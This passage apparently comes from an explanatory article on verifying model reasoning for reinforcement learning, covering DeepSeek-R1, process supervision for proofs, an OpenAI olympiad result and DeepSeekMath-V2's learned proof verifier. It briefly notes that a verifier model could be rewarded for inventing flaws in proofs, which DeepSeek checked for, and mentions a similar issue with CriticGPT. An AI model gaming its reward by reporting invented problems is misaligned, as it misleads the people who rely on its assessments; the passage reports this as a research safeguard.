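DeepSeek's approach works only where a reliable check exists. *DeepSeek-R1* named writing as a task where such a check is hard to build, and described large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. Mathematical proofs pose a similar difficulty, since a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key and one bad step can ruin it. For this reason, Lightman had thought process supervision suited proofs.

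An OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 mathematical olympiad with written proofs, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists gave its proofs 35 of 42 points. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model, told Scientific American that the ability "to grade outputs that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result, and that OpenAI was applying it outside mathematics. She didn't explain how the grading worked, so it isn't known whether the method was developed from the process reward models of 2023.

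DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers more openly. In November 2025, ten months after reporting its failure with process reward models, it released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs. DeepSeek trained one model to find problems in a proof and score it, then used those scores to reward another model for writing better proofs. It also checked whether the problems the verifier reported were real, since the verifier could otherwise be rewarded for inventing them. OpenAI had encountered a similar problem with CriticGPT.
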